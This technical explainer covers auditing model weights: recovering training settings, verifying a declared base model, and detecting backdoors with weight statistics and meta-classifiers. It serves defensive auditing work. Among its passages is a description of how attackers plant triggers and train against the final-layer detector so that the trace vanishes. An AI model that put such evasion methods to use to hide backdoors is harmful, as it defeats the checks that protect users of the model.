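Singular values describe a matrix in more detail. They come from writing it as

W = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V only rotate or reflect, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the factors by which W stretches its inputs in different directions. The first layer in the example has the singular values 3.19 and 2.19. Reordering rows or columns leaves them unchanged. From them one can compute further features such as the stable rank, ‖W‖_F² / σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value. It is close to 1 if a single direction dominates and higher if the stretching is more even. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, which one has to flatten into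 a matrix first. Different ways of flattening give different singular values, so the auditor must treat every model alike.

Singular values don't capture directions. Putterman and colleagues note that reversing the sign of an adapter's B matrix reverses the whole weight change and can ruin the fine-tuned model, but leaves the singular values unchanged.

Reese and colleagues' report also describes a feature from a team at the University of California, San Diego, that uses only the final layer. If a trigger sends images of every class to one target class, the model has to map a much wider range of internal signals to that class than to the others, and positive weights accumulate in its row of the final matrix. The team adds up each row, s_k = Σ_j w_kj, and tests whether one sum is an outlier. Reordering the hidden units doesn't affect the sums. The test needs hidden units whose outputs are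 never negative, such as ReLU units, and it can miss a trigger that affects only one class of images. It can work without reference models, but the auditor can choose a better threshold with a large set of them, because the normal spread of the sums differs between architectures and datasets.

### Sorting, subtracting and normalising

Sorting keeps more of the information. Huster and colleagues flatten each tensor into a list and put the numbers in ascending order:

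T → sort(flatten(T)).

In the example, sorting turns both versions of the first layer into (−1, 1, 2, 3). In every model, the first entry is then the smallest weight, the last is the largest, and the entries between them show the distribution in fine detail. Sorting preserves every value but discards its position. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting along particular dimensions, using singular vectors, and rearranging the models to match one another, but none of these reliably did better than plain sorting.

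If the reference models and the target all started from the same base, the auditor can subtract it from each of them, T → T − T_base. On its own, this makes no difference to whether a linear classifier can separate the two groups. Such a classifier computes w·T + b, and

w·(T − T_base) + b = w·T + (b − w·T_base),

so a different constant b gives exactly the same score. Subtraction becomes useful together with normalising, where one divides by the standard deviation:

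T → (T − T_base) / s(T − T_base).

Subtracting the base model's weights makes s measure how much fine-tuning changed the tensor, instead of mostly reflecting weights that all the models share. Dividing by s then leaves only the pattern of the change. In one TrojAI round on object detection, leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90.

Normalising discards the size of the weight change. This may help detect backdoors, because a longer training run or a higher learning rate can also make the change larger. An auditor who wants to recover the learning rate should probably keep the size as a feature.

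A different kind of normalising removes the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, divides each unit's incoming weights by their length and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number:

w_in → w_in / ‖w_in‖, w_out → ‖w_in‖ · w_out.

In the example, the first unit has incoming weights (1, 2) and an outgoing weight of 4, or (10, 20) and 0.4 after rescaling. Both versions become (0.447, 0.894) and 8.94. This step keeps everything that affects the output, unlike dividing a whole tensor by its standard deviation.

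### When sorting helps and when it hurts

Huster and colleagues ran their detector with and without sorting on seven groups of image classifiers. The first four groups came from a 2022 competition, whose organisers had trained every model from random weights. The other three came from TrojAI, where the models were fine-tuned from a common base.

| Architecture and images | Training | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
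|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits (MNIST) | From scratch | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | From scratch | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | From scratch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs (GTSRB) | From scratch | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, street scenes | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.80 |
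| Vision transformer, street scenes | Fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.81 |

For most of the models trained from scratch, the unsorted weights were of little use to the detector, and in two of the four groups it performed close to chance. Sorting made the weights comparable. The detector also performed poorly on unsorted weights from the clothing networks, which had started from random weights too.

Sorting the weights made detection worse for the fine-tuned models. Huster and colleagues tentatively suggest that models from a common base represent concepts in the same way, so a weight's position carries information that sorting destroys. Suppose that fine-tuning on poisoned data tends to raise one weight from 0.02 to 0.05. In the unsorted list, that weight is in the same place in every model, and a classifier can learn to use it. In a sorted list of a million numbers, the same increase moves the weight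 past thousands of similar ones and barely changes the value at any position.

The explanation is convincing, but not all the evidence fits it. On the public leaderboard for the same TrojAI round, the detector scored 0.99 both with and without sorting, and Huster and colleagues don't explain why their comparison by architecture gave such different results. The CIFAR-100 models also needed no sorting, even though they had started from random weights. An auditor can try both versions on reference models held back from training. For the insurer's model, which has a known base, subtraction without sorting is the natural first choice.

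### Features for LoRA adapters

With adapters, the main problem is the matrix M. Putterman and colleagues compared five ways of dealing with it, passing each result to a small neural network. The tasks included predicting how well an adapted image generator's pictures match their captions, and predicting visible attributes, such as facial hair, of the celebrity whose photographs the adapter was trained on.

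| Features | Unaffected by M? | Error on caption match | Accuracy on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entries of B and A as stored | No | 0.988 | 72.4% |
| B and A rotated to resemble a template adapter | Only if M is a rotation or reflection | 0.175 | 87.2% |
| Singular values of BA | Yes | 0.148 | 77.3% |
| All entries of BA | Yes | 0.169 | 89.1% |
| GL-net | Yes | 0.111 | 91.3% |

The network did no better than guessing at caption matching when it was given the stored matrices. Even the simplest treatment of M brought a large improvement. Singular values were good enough to predict overall quality but much weaker on attributes, which probably depend on the directions that singular values leave out. Yet they were the best features for estimating how many images an adapter had trained on, a task related to one on which Dordevic's meta-model did poorly. The right features depend on what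 the auditor wants to know. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose similar spectral statistics for their backdoor detector.

Multiplying out BA discards nothing that affects the fine-tuned model, but it takes a lot of memory. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries and BA has 16,777,216. GL-net avoids this by first multiplying B and A by small learned matrices, Φ and Ψ, that shorten them to about 32 rows and 32 columns:

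(ΦB)(AΨᵀ) = Φ(BA)Ψᵀ.

The right-hand side depends on B and A only through their product, so M cancels out. The result is a matrix of about 32 × 32.

The rank of the reference adapters also matters. When Putterman and colleagues trained on adapters of rank 4 and tested on ranks from 1 to 32, GL-net and the full product mostly kept their accuracy, except at rank 1. The singular values transferred less well, partly because a higher-rank adapter has more of them and the auditor must truncate the list. An auditor who relies on singular values should include reference adapters of the target's rank.

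### Networks that respect the symmetries

Fixed features discard whatever their designer left out. The alternative is to give all the weights to a neural network whose output cannot depend on the order of the units. If θ stands for the weights and g for any reordering that preserves what the model computes, the network r must satisfy

r(gθ) = r(θ).

A team from the research institute SRI worked out such a design for TrojAI, and Reese and colleagues explain it with a small case. Take a function of three inputs and write it as a sum of a constant, multiples of each input and multiples of each product of two inputs. That takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If the function must give the same result for every ordering of the inputs, the three coefficients in the middle have to be equal, and the last nine can take only two different values, one for squares and one for products of different inputs.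 One can then write the function as

f(x) = a + b Σx_i + c Σx_i² + d (Σx_i)².

The restricted function needs only four coefficients for any number of inputs, whereas an unrestricted function of 1,000 inputs would need 1,001,001. The restriction makes the function much easier to learn from few examples.

The rows and columns of a weight matrix can be reordered separately, so the SRI network uses sums over both. One of its building blocks is XXᵀX, where X is a weight matrix. The singular values of this product are the cubes of those of X, which suggests that the network could learn features similar to singular values, as well as other features. On small PDF-malware detectors, it reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that used histograms of weights and singular values. But ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more than 24 gigabytes of memory, so the team tried the full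 design only on those small models. The team also made its detectors ignore the order of the layers, and suspected that this had reduced accuracy. Unlike hidden units, layers usually can't be reordered without changing what the model computes.

The SRI design works on single matrices, but in a real network, reordering the units of one layer reorders the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next together. Neural functionals account for this. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them from designs for simple networks in 2023 to later versions that also cover transformers. Each layer of a neural functional updates every weight with the same rule, which uses the weight itself and the averages of its row and column. Since an average doesn't depend on order, reordering the model's units only reorders the results, and a final average over all the results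 is the same for any order. However, someone usually has to specify each architecture's symmetries by hand.

Graph metanetworks represent a model as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. A graph neural network then passes information between neighbouring nodes over several rounds. This network distinguishes nodes by their connections rather than their numbering, and the same detector can process models of different shapes. But large models produce very large graphs, and attention layers are easy to represent incorrectly. Kozyra and Bronstein show that one published graph design allows reorderings that change what an attention layer computes and rules out some harmless ones.

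Their own design, from October 2026, uses one node for each group of positions that must change order together, so an 85-million-weight transformer needs 301 nodes instead of about 84,000. A program derives the groups from the model's code, so nobody has to work out the symmetries by hand. On a transformer with ten million weights, a training step used 3.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 20.6 gigabytes for a graph method with about as many weights as this design.

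They tested the method on architectures it had not seen in training, ranking the networks within each architecture by the size of their errors. It achieved a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means none, compared with 0.55 for the best alternative. On architectures larger than any in the training set, it scored 0.75, against 0.58. The method hasn't been shown to find backdoors, and its program rejects models with rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order that most current open language models use. It also doesn't account for continuous symmetries such as the matrix M.

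### Learned representations from model zoos

All these networks learn from labelled models. A representation of the weights can first be learned from unlabelled models, which are far easier to find. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) trains an encoder that compresses a model's weights into a shorter code and a decoder that reconstructs the weights from it. For the reconstruction to be accurate, the encoder has to capture the regularities that trained models share.

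They begin by standardising the weights in each layer. Next they reorder the units of every model B to bring it as close as possible to one fixed reference model A:

π = argmin_π ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²,

where π runs over the permitted reorderings. Trying them all is out of the question, and Han and colleagues note that such matching problems can be computationally intractable, so in practice one uses an approximate search. The weights then go through the encoder in short pieces, which lets the method handle models too large to process at once. Training minimises

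L = (1 − γ) L_rec + γ L_c.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is large when the encoder gives different codes to a model and a reordered copy of it, so the encoder learns to ignore the order rather than being built to ignore it. The weight γ sets the balance between the two terms. The method then averages the codes of all the pieces into one vector per model, and a simple linear model predicts the property of interest from that vector.

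The vector loses any information that the encoder fails to capture or that averaging removes. A backdoor that alters a few weights could disappear at either step, because the training objective depends far more on reconstructing the ordinary weights well. The encoder also depends on the model zoo it was trained on, so it may represent an unusual target poorly.

*Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, 2024), a dissertation on this approach, showed that the codes can be used to predict how accurate a model is, how far its training has progressed and some of its training settings. But on image classifiers with about 12 million weights, Schürholt and colleagues predicted such properties only about as well as existing baselines, which included simple weight statistics. An auditor with a few dozen reference models should therefore try the statistics first.

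## Recovering training settings from weights

Simple statistics are also enough to recover several training settings from small networks. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Classifying the classifier* with 16,000 image classifiers they had trained, each with about 20,000 to 390,000 weights.

### Sixteen thousand small networks

For each network, the team drew the settings at random. These are the six settings that they tried to recover from networks of a single fixed architecture:

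| Setting | Options | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 20% |
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSProp, gradient descent with momentum | 33% |
| Activation (the fixed function in each unit) | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | 25% |
| Initialisation (how the starting weights are chosen) | Constant, random normal, Glorot uniform, Glorot normal | 25% |
| Augmentation (random changes to the training images) | Off, on | 50% |
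| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 25% |

The learning rate also varied, between 0.0002 and 0.005, but they did not try to recover it.

Some combinations of settings failed to produce a working classifier, so the team discarded every network below a minimum accuracy, such as 80% on MNIST's handwritten digits or 25% on CIFAR-10's photographs, which are harder to classify. This removed about 12% of the 3,000 networks with the fixed architecture and 19% of the 13,000 with varying architectures. The results therefore apply only to models that learned their task, which is a reasonable restriction for an auditor because nobody is likely to buy a model that didn't.

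The first meta-classifier was a deep network that took all 92,868 weights of a model with the fixed architecture as input. It predicted every setting in the table fairly accurately except batch size. Dordevic puts its accuracy on augmentation at around 80%.

Eilertsen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on simple statistics of the weights, and it was not far behind the deep network, especially at predicting the dataset, optimizer and activation function. For each kind of weight in each layer, they computed the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles, both of the weights and of the differences between neighbouring weights, which gave 480 numbers per model. The classifier did worse when they pooled the statistics over the whole model, so an auditor would do better to keep the layers separate.

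The second experiment used the networks with varying architectures. Each meta-classifier received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the model, about 5% of the total on average, with no information about which layers they came from. The deep meta-classifier still performed well, partly because it was trained on more models. The linear one did poorly because it could no longer use the statistics of a particular layer. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of consecutive weights, which the team varied from 100 to 20,000.

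This second experiment also covered features of the architecture, such as the size of the filters in the convolutional layers. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image. A classifier given only weights from the last, fully connected layers could predict the filter size in the earlier convolutional layers to some extent, so a choice about one part of a network can detectably affect the weights in another.

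### Where the traces are

The linear classifier gives each of its 480 numbers a coefficient, and large coefficients show which weights it relied on.

The most useful numbers for identifying the dataset came from the filters of the first convolutional layer, especially the extremes of the differences between neighbouring weights. These filters respond to simple features such as edges, so their statistics depend closely on the training images. Most of the information about the optimizer was in the biases of the convolutional layers, which are learned constants that units add to their sums. Most of the information about the activation function was in the running averages stored in the fully connected layers by batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals between layers. Traces of the initialisation were spread over the whole network.

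A linear classifier finds traces of the training settings most easily in the biases and batch-normalisation weights, but other weights contain them too. In a preliminary experiment with about 4,000 models, Eilertsen and colleagues removed all the biases and batch-normalisation weights before giving the remaining weights to their deep classifiers, and the accuracy hardly changed. An uploader who wanted to hide which optimizer they used would probably have to alter much more than the biases.

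Initialisation was the easiest setting to recognise from a short run of weights, but the options were very different. One scheme set every weight to 0.1, and another drew the weights with a standard deviation of 1. In the Glorot schemes, the spread depends on the size of the layer. For a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs, the standard deviation is √(2/192), or about 0.10. Networks that started from the first two schemes performed clearly worse, so a competent developer would seldom choose either. An auditor is more likely to face two sensible schemes, which should be harder to tell apart.

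The team also tested snapshots from different stages of training. Traces of the initialisation faded fastest in the first and last layers, which suggests that these layers move away from their starting weights sooner than the middle layers. At the end of training, the classifier could still detect the initialisation throughout the network.

### The effect of the random seed

Dordevic's dissertation covers more settings, including the learning rate. It uses two existing collections of digit classifiers, the first from 30,000 training runs that shared one random seed and the second from runs with varying seeds. The meta-model is a transformer that reads the weights in chunks, layer by layer. For numerical settings, the table gives R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

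| Setting | One shared seed | Varied seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | 99.7% correct | Not tested |
| Initialisation | 95.4% correct | 63.2% correct |
| Activation | 89.9% correct | 82.8% correct |
| Passes through the data so far | R² = 0.63 | R² = 0.23 |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random in training) | R² = 0.60 | Not tested |
| Learning rate | R² = 0.57 | Not tested |
| L2 regularisation (penalty on large weights) | R² = 0.53 | Not tested |

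When the seed, data and architecture are fixed, the settings completely determine the final weights, so the meta-model only has to learn to reverse that mapping. When the seeds vary, the same settings lead to different weights, and every prediction that Dordevic repeated became less accurate. The size of the collection also contributed to the drop, because the meta-model learned from only 6,500 snapshots in the collection with varied seeds, compared with about 190,000 in the first.

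The auditor of the insurer's model does not know the uploader's seed, so the right-hand column applies, and it has no entry for the learning rate. Even the left-hand column's R² of 0.57 is modest, since it means the typical error is √(1 − 0.57), or about 0.65, times the error from always guessing the average. An auditor could use such an estimate to question a claimed learning rate that is far off, but not to choose between 0.001 and 0.002.

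The same meta-model was much better at predicting a classifier's accuracy than its training settings, with an R² for accuracy of 0.99 in the first collection and 0.96 in the second. An auditor seldom needs this prediction, since anyone with a few labelled examples can measure accuracy directly.

Dordevic also suggests that the meta-model was so much better at naming the missing digit when the outputs came in a fixed order because it could probably use a regular pattern in the last layer, without recognising what the network had learned about each digit. Both versions of the task needed many reference models. With 500 instead of 5,000, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points in the fixed order and by 17 in a shuffled one.

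### What adapters reveal about their training data

Researchers studying LoRA adapters have concentrated on the training data. Putterman and colleagues list predicting the training settings among their aims, and they varied these settings in two of their three collections, but they report results only on the training data and the quality of the fine-tuned model.

One collection has 2,046 adapters for an image generator, two for every possible selection from ten classes of object, with one training picture per selected class. GL-net, the network that treats equivalent versions of an adapter as the same, identified whether a given class had been in the training data with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for predictions from the singular values. The singular values gave better predictions of the number of training pictures, with 73.1% accuracy compared with 46.8% for GL-net.

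Putterman and colleagues explain this result by supposing that GL-net decides separately whether each class is present, with 90.4% accuracy, and adds up the classes it finds. The total is right when GL-net makes no errors or when its false alarms and misses cancel out, which should happen 46.1% of the time, almost exactly the observed figure. By the same calculation, predictions from the singular values should have been right only 21% of the time, so the singular values must contain information about dataset size that doesn't depend on recognising the dataset's contents.

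Text was harder. The team fine-tuned 2,000 adapters for Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on science exam questions from randomly chosen sources. Several methods predicted the fine-tuned model's loss on held-out questions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. But the best method for detecting whether a given source had been included was right 62.5% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. The insurer is therefore unlikely to learn from the weights whether the training data included letters reporting fraud.

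Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, focused on the number of training images. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on one to six images, keeping the other settings fixed. Training on fewer images changed the weights more. They attribute this to overfitting, because a model memorises a small set faster.

DSiRe estimates dataset size from the singular values of each adapted layer. For every layer of the target, it finds the reference adapter with the most similar singular values and counts that adapter's dataset size as one vote. It then predicts the size with the most votes. In the main tests, the references were 75 or 90 adapters trained on 15 collections of images, and the targets came from 35 other collections.

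| Numbers of images tested | Average error | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.36 images | 69.3% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1.48 images | 86.1% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 41.8 images | 91.9% |

The average error of 0.36 images is for the smallest range, where the method is still wrong almost a third of the time. Accuracy is higher in the other rows because the sizes are more widely spaced and therefore easier to tell apart. The method can only predict sizes that occur among its references, so it would have to assign an adapter trained on 300 images to one of the five sizes in the last row.

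Voting affects accuracy more than the choice of statistic does. In the middle range, comparing all the layers at once instead of having them vote separately lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 48.6%, while replacing the singular values with a single norm per layer lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Salama and colleagues also changed the training setup. Using random seeds reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points, and using a different batch size reduced it by a similar amount. Accuracy was 77.4% on a different version of Stable Diffusion. Flipping some of the training images left to right caused the largest drop, to 59.7%. This is a common form of augmentation, so an uploader could defeat the method unintentionally.

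These results make it somewhat more plausible that an auditor could catch an uploader who claims to have trained on 50,000 letters but used 500. But the tests used at most 1,000 images, and letters may not leave the same traces as images. The auditor would also have to know the other settings well enough to copy them in the reference models.

### Checking the declared starting model

An auditor can usually check the declared starting model by subtracting its weights from those of the uploaded model. This fails if the uploader has reordered the hidden units or replaced the vocabulary, because the weights of the two models then no longer line up.

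*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) describes a test that can handle such changes. It starts with the embedding matrix, which has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Let E and E′ be the two models' rows for their shared tokens.

1. Compute M = EᵀE′ and from it U = M(MᵀM)^(−1/2). This is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that best turns one set of rows into the other.
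2. Find the reordering P that agrees most closely with U, by maximising t = Tr(PUᵀ), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.
3. Estimate the probability of so close an agreement between unrelated models as p = d! · e^(−t²/2). The factor d! allows for the number of reorderings that the search could have chosen from.

For a model with d = 4,096, the factor d! is about e^29,979. At t = 245, the exponent is −30,012, so p is around 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the weights lined up perfectly, t would be 4,096, so agreement that is far from perfect can still rule out coincidence.

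The test relies on a symmetry of language models. Rotating all of a model's internal directions consistently doesn't change its output or its loss. The gradient of the loss along such a rotation is therefore zero, so further training doesn't change the orientation. Two models that started from different random weights have unrelated orientations, even if they trained on the same data. The argument holds exactly only under ideal conditions and for certain optimizers, which don't include Adam, the one most developers use. But Zhang and Goldstein report very strong results even for models trained with a version of Adam on trillions of additional tokens.

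Zhang and Goldstein's test reached an accuracy and an AUC of 1.000 on LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognising related language models. Two earlier weight-only methods had reached AUCs of 0.994 and 0.995. No other training choice discussed here is nearly as easy to recover as a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of disguises could evade the test, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one when the uploader may have tried to hide the origin.

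A positive result shows that the models share an origin, but not which came first or which member of a family the uploader started from. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of language models by the norms of their weight matrices. For each kind of matrix, they listed the norms layer by layer and computed the correlation between the two models' lists. The scores distinguished three kinds of pairs, which were unrelated models, models of different sizes from the same series, and models with a common base. Pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from one developer, averaged 0.479, between the scores for unrelated models and those for models from the same series.

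But all pairs with a common base scored close to 1. Llama 3.1 and its instruction-tuned version, for example, scored 0.997. If the insurer's card names the base model but the uploader started from the instruction-tuned one, the auditor could not detect this from the score. The auditor could instead subtract each public version's weights from the target's and see which difference is smallest.

### Why some settings cannot be separated

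Different settings can lead to similar weights, as Dordevic notes, and then no method can determine from the weights alone which settings the developer used. In one common case, a developer whose computer cannot hold eight examples at once may process two at a time and adjust the weights only after adding up the results of four such rounds. If the network treats each example separately, the weights end up the same, except for rounding, as if the developer had processed all eight together. One model card might give the batch size as 2 and another as 8, and an auditor could not tell from the weights which was right.

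The learning rate and the batch size are harder to separate for a different reason. In plain gradient descent, one step changes the weights θ to

θ − (η/B) Σ g_i(θ),

where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and g_i(θ) the gradient for example i. Now compare two steps with η and B with a single step on the same examples with 2η and 2B. The factor in front of the sum is η/B in both cases. The only difference is that the second of the two small steps uses gradients from slightly updated weights.

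Suppose a single weight w starts at 0 and is trained on two examples, y = 2 and y = 4, with the loss (w − y)²/2, whose gradient is w − y. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the first step moves w to 0.2 and the second moves it to 0.2 + 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.58. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a batch size of 2, the average gradient is −3 and a single step moves w to 0.6, a difference of about 3%. If both learning rates are ten times smaller, the final weights are 0.0598 and 0.06, which differ by only about 0.3%.

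That much is algebra, but that the similarity lasts through a whole training run is a conjecture, since small differences could either grow or disappear among the random effects of the seed. If it does last, an auditor could at best recover the ratio η/B. The auditor would then be unable to distinguish a model card that gives a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 32 from one that gives 0.0004 and 64, but could still detect a learning rate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

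The conjecture would help to explain why Eilertsen and colleagues could not recover the batch size. Their batch sizes varied by a factor of eight and their learning rates, independently, by a factor of 25, so it would be hard to infer the batch size from the ratio alone. But two of their three optimizers rescale the gradients, and the algebra above doesn't apply to them. Another possible explanation is that the batch size leaves only a weak trace. One could test this by training pairs of models with the same ratio but different batch sizes and checking whether a meta-classifier can tell them apart.

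*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) draws on statistical physics to divide training settings into two broad groups, those that control how noisy the training is (temperature) and those that control the amount of data relative to the size of the model (load). Varying the two produces distinct phases, such as underfitted and overfitted models. Models within a phase are relatively alike, with abrupt changes at the boundaries, so it may be easier to recover a model's phase than its exact settings. The usual measures of phase, such as training loss, need the training data, so an auditor who has only the weights would have to learn the phases from reference models. The paper's 12 published collections, with about 2,500 models, would be suitable for trying this.

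The number of training steps adds to the ambiguity. As long as the gradients stay roughly constant, twice as many steps at half the learning rate produce about the same weight change. In an adapter, a large weight change could mean a high learning rate, a long training run or, as Salama and colleagues found, a small dataset. The auditor should therefore vary all three among the reference models and report every combination that fits the target. (Repeating the training with the claimed settings would be a stronger check, but it requires the data.)

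### Full-size language models

The studies that recovered an optimizer, an activation or a learning rate used image classifiers with fewer than 400,000 weights. Experiments by Chen and colleagues on language models with billions of weights provide some evidence about two other settings, the amount of fine-tuning data and the training method.

They used a finer score than the norms. For each weight matrix, they took the 256 left singular vectors with the highest singular values, which are the directions in which the matrix's output is largest. The columns of U_a and U_b are these directions in two models, and the singular values of U_aᵀU_b are the cosines of the angles between the two sets. A value of 1 means a direction is common to both sets, and 0 means a direction in one is at right angles to everything in the other. The score averages the three lowest values for each matrix and then concentrates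 on the layers that differ most, so it responds to changes that affect only a small part of the model.

The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on different shares of Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. The score between the base and the fine-tuned model was 0.976 with 10% of the data, 0.935 with 25%, 0.903 with 50% and 0.889 with all of it. Llama's official instruction-tuned version, whose training was much larger and more varied, scored 0.814.

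More data thus moved the weights further from the base, whereas Salama and colleagues found larger weight changes with less data. The two results use different measures, one of direction and the other of size, but the number of training steps probably matters too. Salama and colleagues kept it fixed, but a developer who makes a fixed number of passes through the data takes more steps when the dataset is larger. An auditor who ignored this could mistake a large dataset for a small one, or the reverse.

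The official models also show that a single score means little without suitable references. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored 0.823 against their bases at 7 billion weights and 0.632 at 14 billion, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 scored 0.208 at 4 billion. A target that scores 0.9 might have been trained on half of Alpaca, or on different data with a different learning rate.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with three different methods on the same data. PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, mainly changed the matrices that compute the attention queries. RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring answers, had more effect on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed the measured directions least. The researchers already knew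 how each model had been trained. To use this pattern to identify an unknown model's training method, an auditor would need to show that it holds across many runs with different seeds, data and learning rates.

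## Detecting backdoors with classifiers trained on labelled models

A backdoor has to leave a trace in the weights, because they store the planted behaviour, whereas a batch size may leave almost none. A detector needs a trace that is similar across many backdoored models. The best-understood example is in the last layer of an image classifier, where an auditor can find it with simple arithmetic. Most other traces are harder to describe, so researchers train a classifier on labelled models to detect them.

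### The trace in the final layer

The final layer has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies each row by the features that the earlier layers have computed from the image, and the class with the highest total wins. The team behind the row-sum test for TrojAI, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, explain why the target class's row should stand out by looking at a single training step:

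W_i → W_i + η(y_i − p_i)z.

Here W_i is the row for class i, η is the learning rate, z is the image's features, and p_i is the network's predicted probability for class i. The label y_i is 1 if the example is labelled i and 0 otherwise. If the features are ReLU outputs, they are never negative, so a row's sum can rise only on examples labelled with its class.

Suppose an image of class 1 contains the trigger and the attacker has labelled it class 3. Its features are (1, 2, 0), the network gives the three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Row 3 gains 0.1 × 0.9 × (1, 2, 0), which raises its sum by 0.27. The sums of rows 1 and 2 fall by 0.21 and 0.06. With the correct label, the sum of row 1 would have risen by only 0.09, because the network already gave class 1 a probability of 0.7. The attacker repeats this with images from every class, so the target's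 row gains from images of all classes, while each other row gains only from images of its own class.

To decide whether one row stands out, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest).

Suppose a classifier has eight classes whose row sums are −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.8. Then Q = 1.5/2.4 = 0.625. This exceeds the published threshold for eight values, 0.468 at 90% confidence, so the auditor would suspect a backdoor and name the last class as its target. If the largest sum were 0.6 instead, Q would be 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, and the auditor would find nothing unusual.

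Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. When the trigger was an Instagram filter over the whole image, the paper gives two miss rates at a false positive rate of 9%: 2% in the text and 16.3% in a table. The higher figure fits better with the paper's remark that more of these models had low Q values.

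The trace also tended to be stronger in models with a larger share of poisoned training data. The correlation between that share and Q was 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. An attacker who poisons less of the data is therefore harder to catch, though the backdoor may also be less reliable.

The test failed on a model that estimates people's ages. Its backdoor had raised the target's row and lowered the others, as expected, but the target's row had started unusually low and did not end up the highest. An auditor with the original model could have subtracted its weights and seen the rise.

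An attacker who knows about the test can also train against it. Fields and colleagues added a penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the whole layer's average, and the outlier disappeared. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty left a new trace by pushing many weights in the target's row to nearly the same small negative value, but an auditor would have to know to look for it.

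Many language models lack the non-negative features that the test needs, so the insurer's auditor could not rely on it for a letter-sorting model.

### Why larger norms don't give a backdoor away

The average weight norms of clean and backdoored models overlap heavily. When Huster and colleagues used the average norm to tell clean ResNet image classifiers from backdoored ones in one TrojAI round, they were right half the time, no better than chance.

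This doesn't contradict the final-layer result, because a norm ignores signs. Suppose the target's row in the example above is (0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4), with a sum of 1.8, and the runner-up's is (0.9, −0.5, −0.4, 0.3), with a sum of 0.3. Their norms are 0.93 and 1.14. The target's row has the smaller norm, and its sum stands out only because its weights all have the same sign. Detection therefore depends on knowing which weights a backdoor changes and in which direction. Nobody has an equally simple theory of those changes outside the final layer, which is the main reason for learning them from examples.

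### From querying models to reading weights

An early detector of this kind did not read weights at all. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a meta-classifier on models' answers to ten inputs, a method they call Meta Neural Trojan Detection. For each task they trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored reference models. They could not know what trigger an attacker would choose, so they gave each backdoored model a random one:

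x′ = (1 − m)x + m((1 − α)t + αx).

In this formula, x is the original input, t the trigger pattern and α its transparency. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. With α = 0, the pattern replaces the pixels under it. With α = 0.9, a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a pattern of brightness 0.9 becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, a change that is hard to notice. The target class and the share of poisoned data also varied at random.

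The ten inputs start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier so that the reference models' outputs separate the two groups as well as possible. A classifier with ten classes gives ten outputs per input, or 100 numbers per model. The method needs gradients only from the reference models, so the auditor can test the target model by querying it, without having its weights.

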